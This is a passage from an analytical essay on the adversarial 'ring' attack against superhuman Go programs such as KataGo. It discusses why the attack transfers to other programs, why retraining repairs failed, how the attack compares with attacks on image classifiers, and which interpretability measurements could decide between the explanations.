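Without further training, the ring attacker won only a few percent of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which is still remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. It beat ELF OpenGo 3.5% of the time. In the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, the researchers who developed the attack calculated that a person who beat the world's top-ranked human at that rate would have a rating of about 3,245, high enough for the world's top 250. Wu thinks the attacker did worse against these programs than against KataGo mainly because it had trained only against KataGo.

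Another participant in that discussion saw a parallel with image attacks, which also transfer between separately trained networks. The researchers who developed the Go attack had suggested that similar training methods and designs might produce similar rules of thumb, and therefore the same weaknesses. That would explain why attacks transfer among Go programs and among image classifiers, but it does not show that both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness. Any shared fault would let an attack transfer, and Go programs could share one fault while image classifiers share another.

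High confidence is even weaker evidence. Much of KataGo's confidence in these games is justified, because it is winning until it misses its last chance to save the ring. Its clear error is staying confident after that point, as it often does.

Wang and colleagues report that the attacker's own estimates during these games change more slowly and are less confident. This suggests that a neural network can learn to judge these positions more cautiously if it has seen enough of them, but it does not explain why KataGo misjudges them. Both KataGo and image classifiers learn to give confident answers on familiar data, and their training does not teach them to be cautious on unfamiliar data.

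Failed repairs also have several possible explanations. In the same discussion, one commenter predicted that if convolutions prevented KataGo from recognising rings in general, it would learn to avoid rings in one corner, lose to rings in another, forget the first lesson while learning the second, and repeat the cycle. Later experiments partly matched this prediction. The retrained attacker moved its ring from the corner to the side of the board, but in the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues found that each new version of KataGo could still beat the earlier attackers, so forgetting was not the problem.

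Adversarial training of image networks has also worked better than this comparison suggests, and in that setting the trainer can generate new attacks at every step. Tseng and colleagues say that the resources needed to find attacks limited their defence in Go, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully. The repairs may therefore have failed because they covered too few attacks, whatever causes the underlying error.

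### A general warning or a curiosity

Wang and colleagues present the exploit as evidence that greater ability does not always make a system robust. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it is far stronger than any human and trained in a game where every opponent tries to win. They acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable and recommend testing strong programs in other games.

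Tseng and colleagues also argue that if researchers cannot make a superhuman program robust in a game with fixed rules and a limited choice of moves, doing so will probably be harder in open-ended settings. This is plausible but hard to infer from Go alone. Although one game can disprove the claim that superhuman strength guarantees robustness, it cannot show how common such weaknesses are elsewhere.

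Some commentators called the exploit a curiosity, a flaw in one type of network that further training would soon remove. In an early version of this view, only KataGo had the problem. A commenter who suggested this in the discussion with Wu withdrew the claim after learning that other leading programs also misjudged rings. Wu described it as a general problem for convolutional networks trained by AlphaZero's method.

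The transformer experiment then showed that programs without convolutions can have the weakness too. Someone who had suspected convolutions conceded this in a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, a forum post about the attempted repairs, but added that the attack on the transformer looks different, so the original attack might still depend on convolutions. Tseng and colleagues classify both as ring attacks. A program's design still affects how often the attack works. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced the attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%.

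Another objection is that the attack conditions are unfair. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. One commenter compared this to questioning a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times. People might well reveal exploitable habits under such conditions. But KataGo's mistake is no less serious, since anyone can download the program, and people who learned the attack have also used it against other programs.

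The exploit also came up in a debate about whether different learners converge on the same natural concepts. One participant counted KataGo as evidence against this, because liberties are a simple concept and the program appears to have learned something slightly different. Wu replied that the correct and faulty ways of counting liberties are both simple, and that ordinary games contain too little evidence to favour the correct one. If he is right, the case is better evidence of gaps in the data than it is evidence against natural concepts.

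### Measurements that would decide the matter

To judge how common errors are, researchers need to count the positions that have one nearby. They could draw positions at random from ordinary games and check each for a serious error within one, two or five added stones. They would have to use histories that could plausibly occur, to meet the objection to Lan and colleagues' inputs. If most positions had such an error nearby, Go programs would resemble image classifiers much more closely than the ring attack suggests.

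Another experiment could test whether two of KataGo's weaknesses have a common source. Researchers would train one copy of the 2022 network on ring positions and another for equally long on ordinary games, then run Lan and colleagues' attack on both. If the ring training also reduced the errors from meaningless stones, the two weaknesses would probably have a common source. If it reduced only the ring errors, KataGo would have at least two separate faults, and a single explanation for both Go and photographs would be less likely.

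Wu's hypothesis requires a look inside the network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses three methods that could help:

- Probing trains a simple model to read a quantity from the network's internal values. A probe that reads liberty counts correctly on ordinary groups should read too many on rings if the hypothesis is right.
- Activation patching copies internal values from one input to another. Copying them from a broken ring to a closed one would show which values cause the misjudgement.
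- Ablation switches off part of a network to find out what depends on it.

Researchers have done little of this work on Go. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), one earlier study of Leela Zero measured only how far the network's predictions diverge. The paper also cites evidence that networks can do arithmetic with many rules of thumb instead of one general method. If KataGo counts liberties that way, a probe might find no single faulty count.

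Even a confirmed counting error would explain only the Go exploit. To establish a common cause, researchers would have to change the suspected cause in both kinds of system and find that both weaknesses shrink. Superposition is a candidate, but researchers can't yet change it in a real network. They could start by counting the active features in KataGo's network on closed and broken rings. Projected gradient descent sharply raised this count in the image network that Gorton and Lewis studied. A similar jump when a ring closes would be the first internal sign that the two failures are related. An unchanged count would suggest that KataGo's error comes from a specific faulty calculation.
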